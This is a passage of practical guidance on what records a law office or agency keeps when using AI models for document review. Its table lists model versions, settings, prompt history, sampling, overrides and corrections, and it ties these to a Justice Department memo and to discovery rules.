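CLF's trouble began because it had no complete record of the prompts. An office can easily avoid this by saving prompts as it works, but it can't reconstruct them from memory a year later. Some contracts provide for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. This suits privileged text, but the office then has to keep the only copy. On 3 December the Justice Department told prosecutors investigating companies to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo gives zero data retention as an example and creates no new legal duty. The memo doesn't concern document review specifically, but the same kind of account would help a lawyer defend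 a signature under Rule 26(g) or a claim under Rule 502(b).

| Record | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider, the exact version and the date of every run |
| Settings | Temperature, cutoff, output format, and the software that extracted the text |
| Prompt history | Every version used on real documents, with its author, date and reason for change, and any examples or lists of lawyers it included |
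| Excluded files | Search terms, skipped file types and processing errors, with the number of documents in each group and who reviewed them, if anyone |
| Sample design | The target set in advance, how the office drew the sample, who labelled it and whether they could see the model's labels |
| Results | The full table of counts with intervals, before and after anyone changed a reference label |
| Overrides | The model's label, the reviewer's label, the reviewer's name and the fact that decided it |
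| Corrections | Mistakes found after release, requests to return documents, and any later change to the prompt |

The office should also save the model's original output for each document, because running the same prompt again may give a different label, and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time anyone asks. For withheld government records, the reviewer should note during the review what decision is pending and what harm is expected from disclosure, because a lawsuit may come two years later, when the aide who wrote a withheld email has left and nobody remembers what the agency was deciding.

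It helps to store the counts, exclusions and sample design in a separate file from the lawyers' notes and draft prompts. If a judge orders the office to disclose its error rates, or the office decides to offer them, it can then hand over that file without first reviewing the notes and prompts for privilege.
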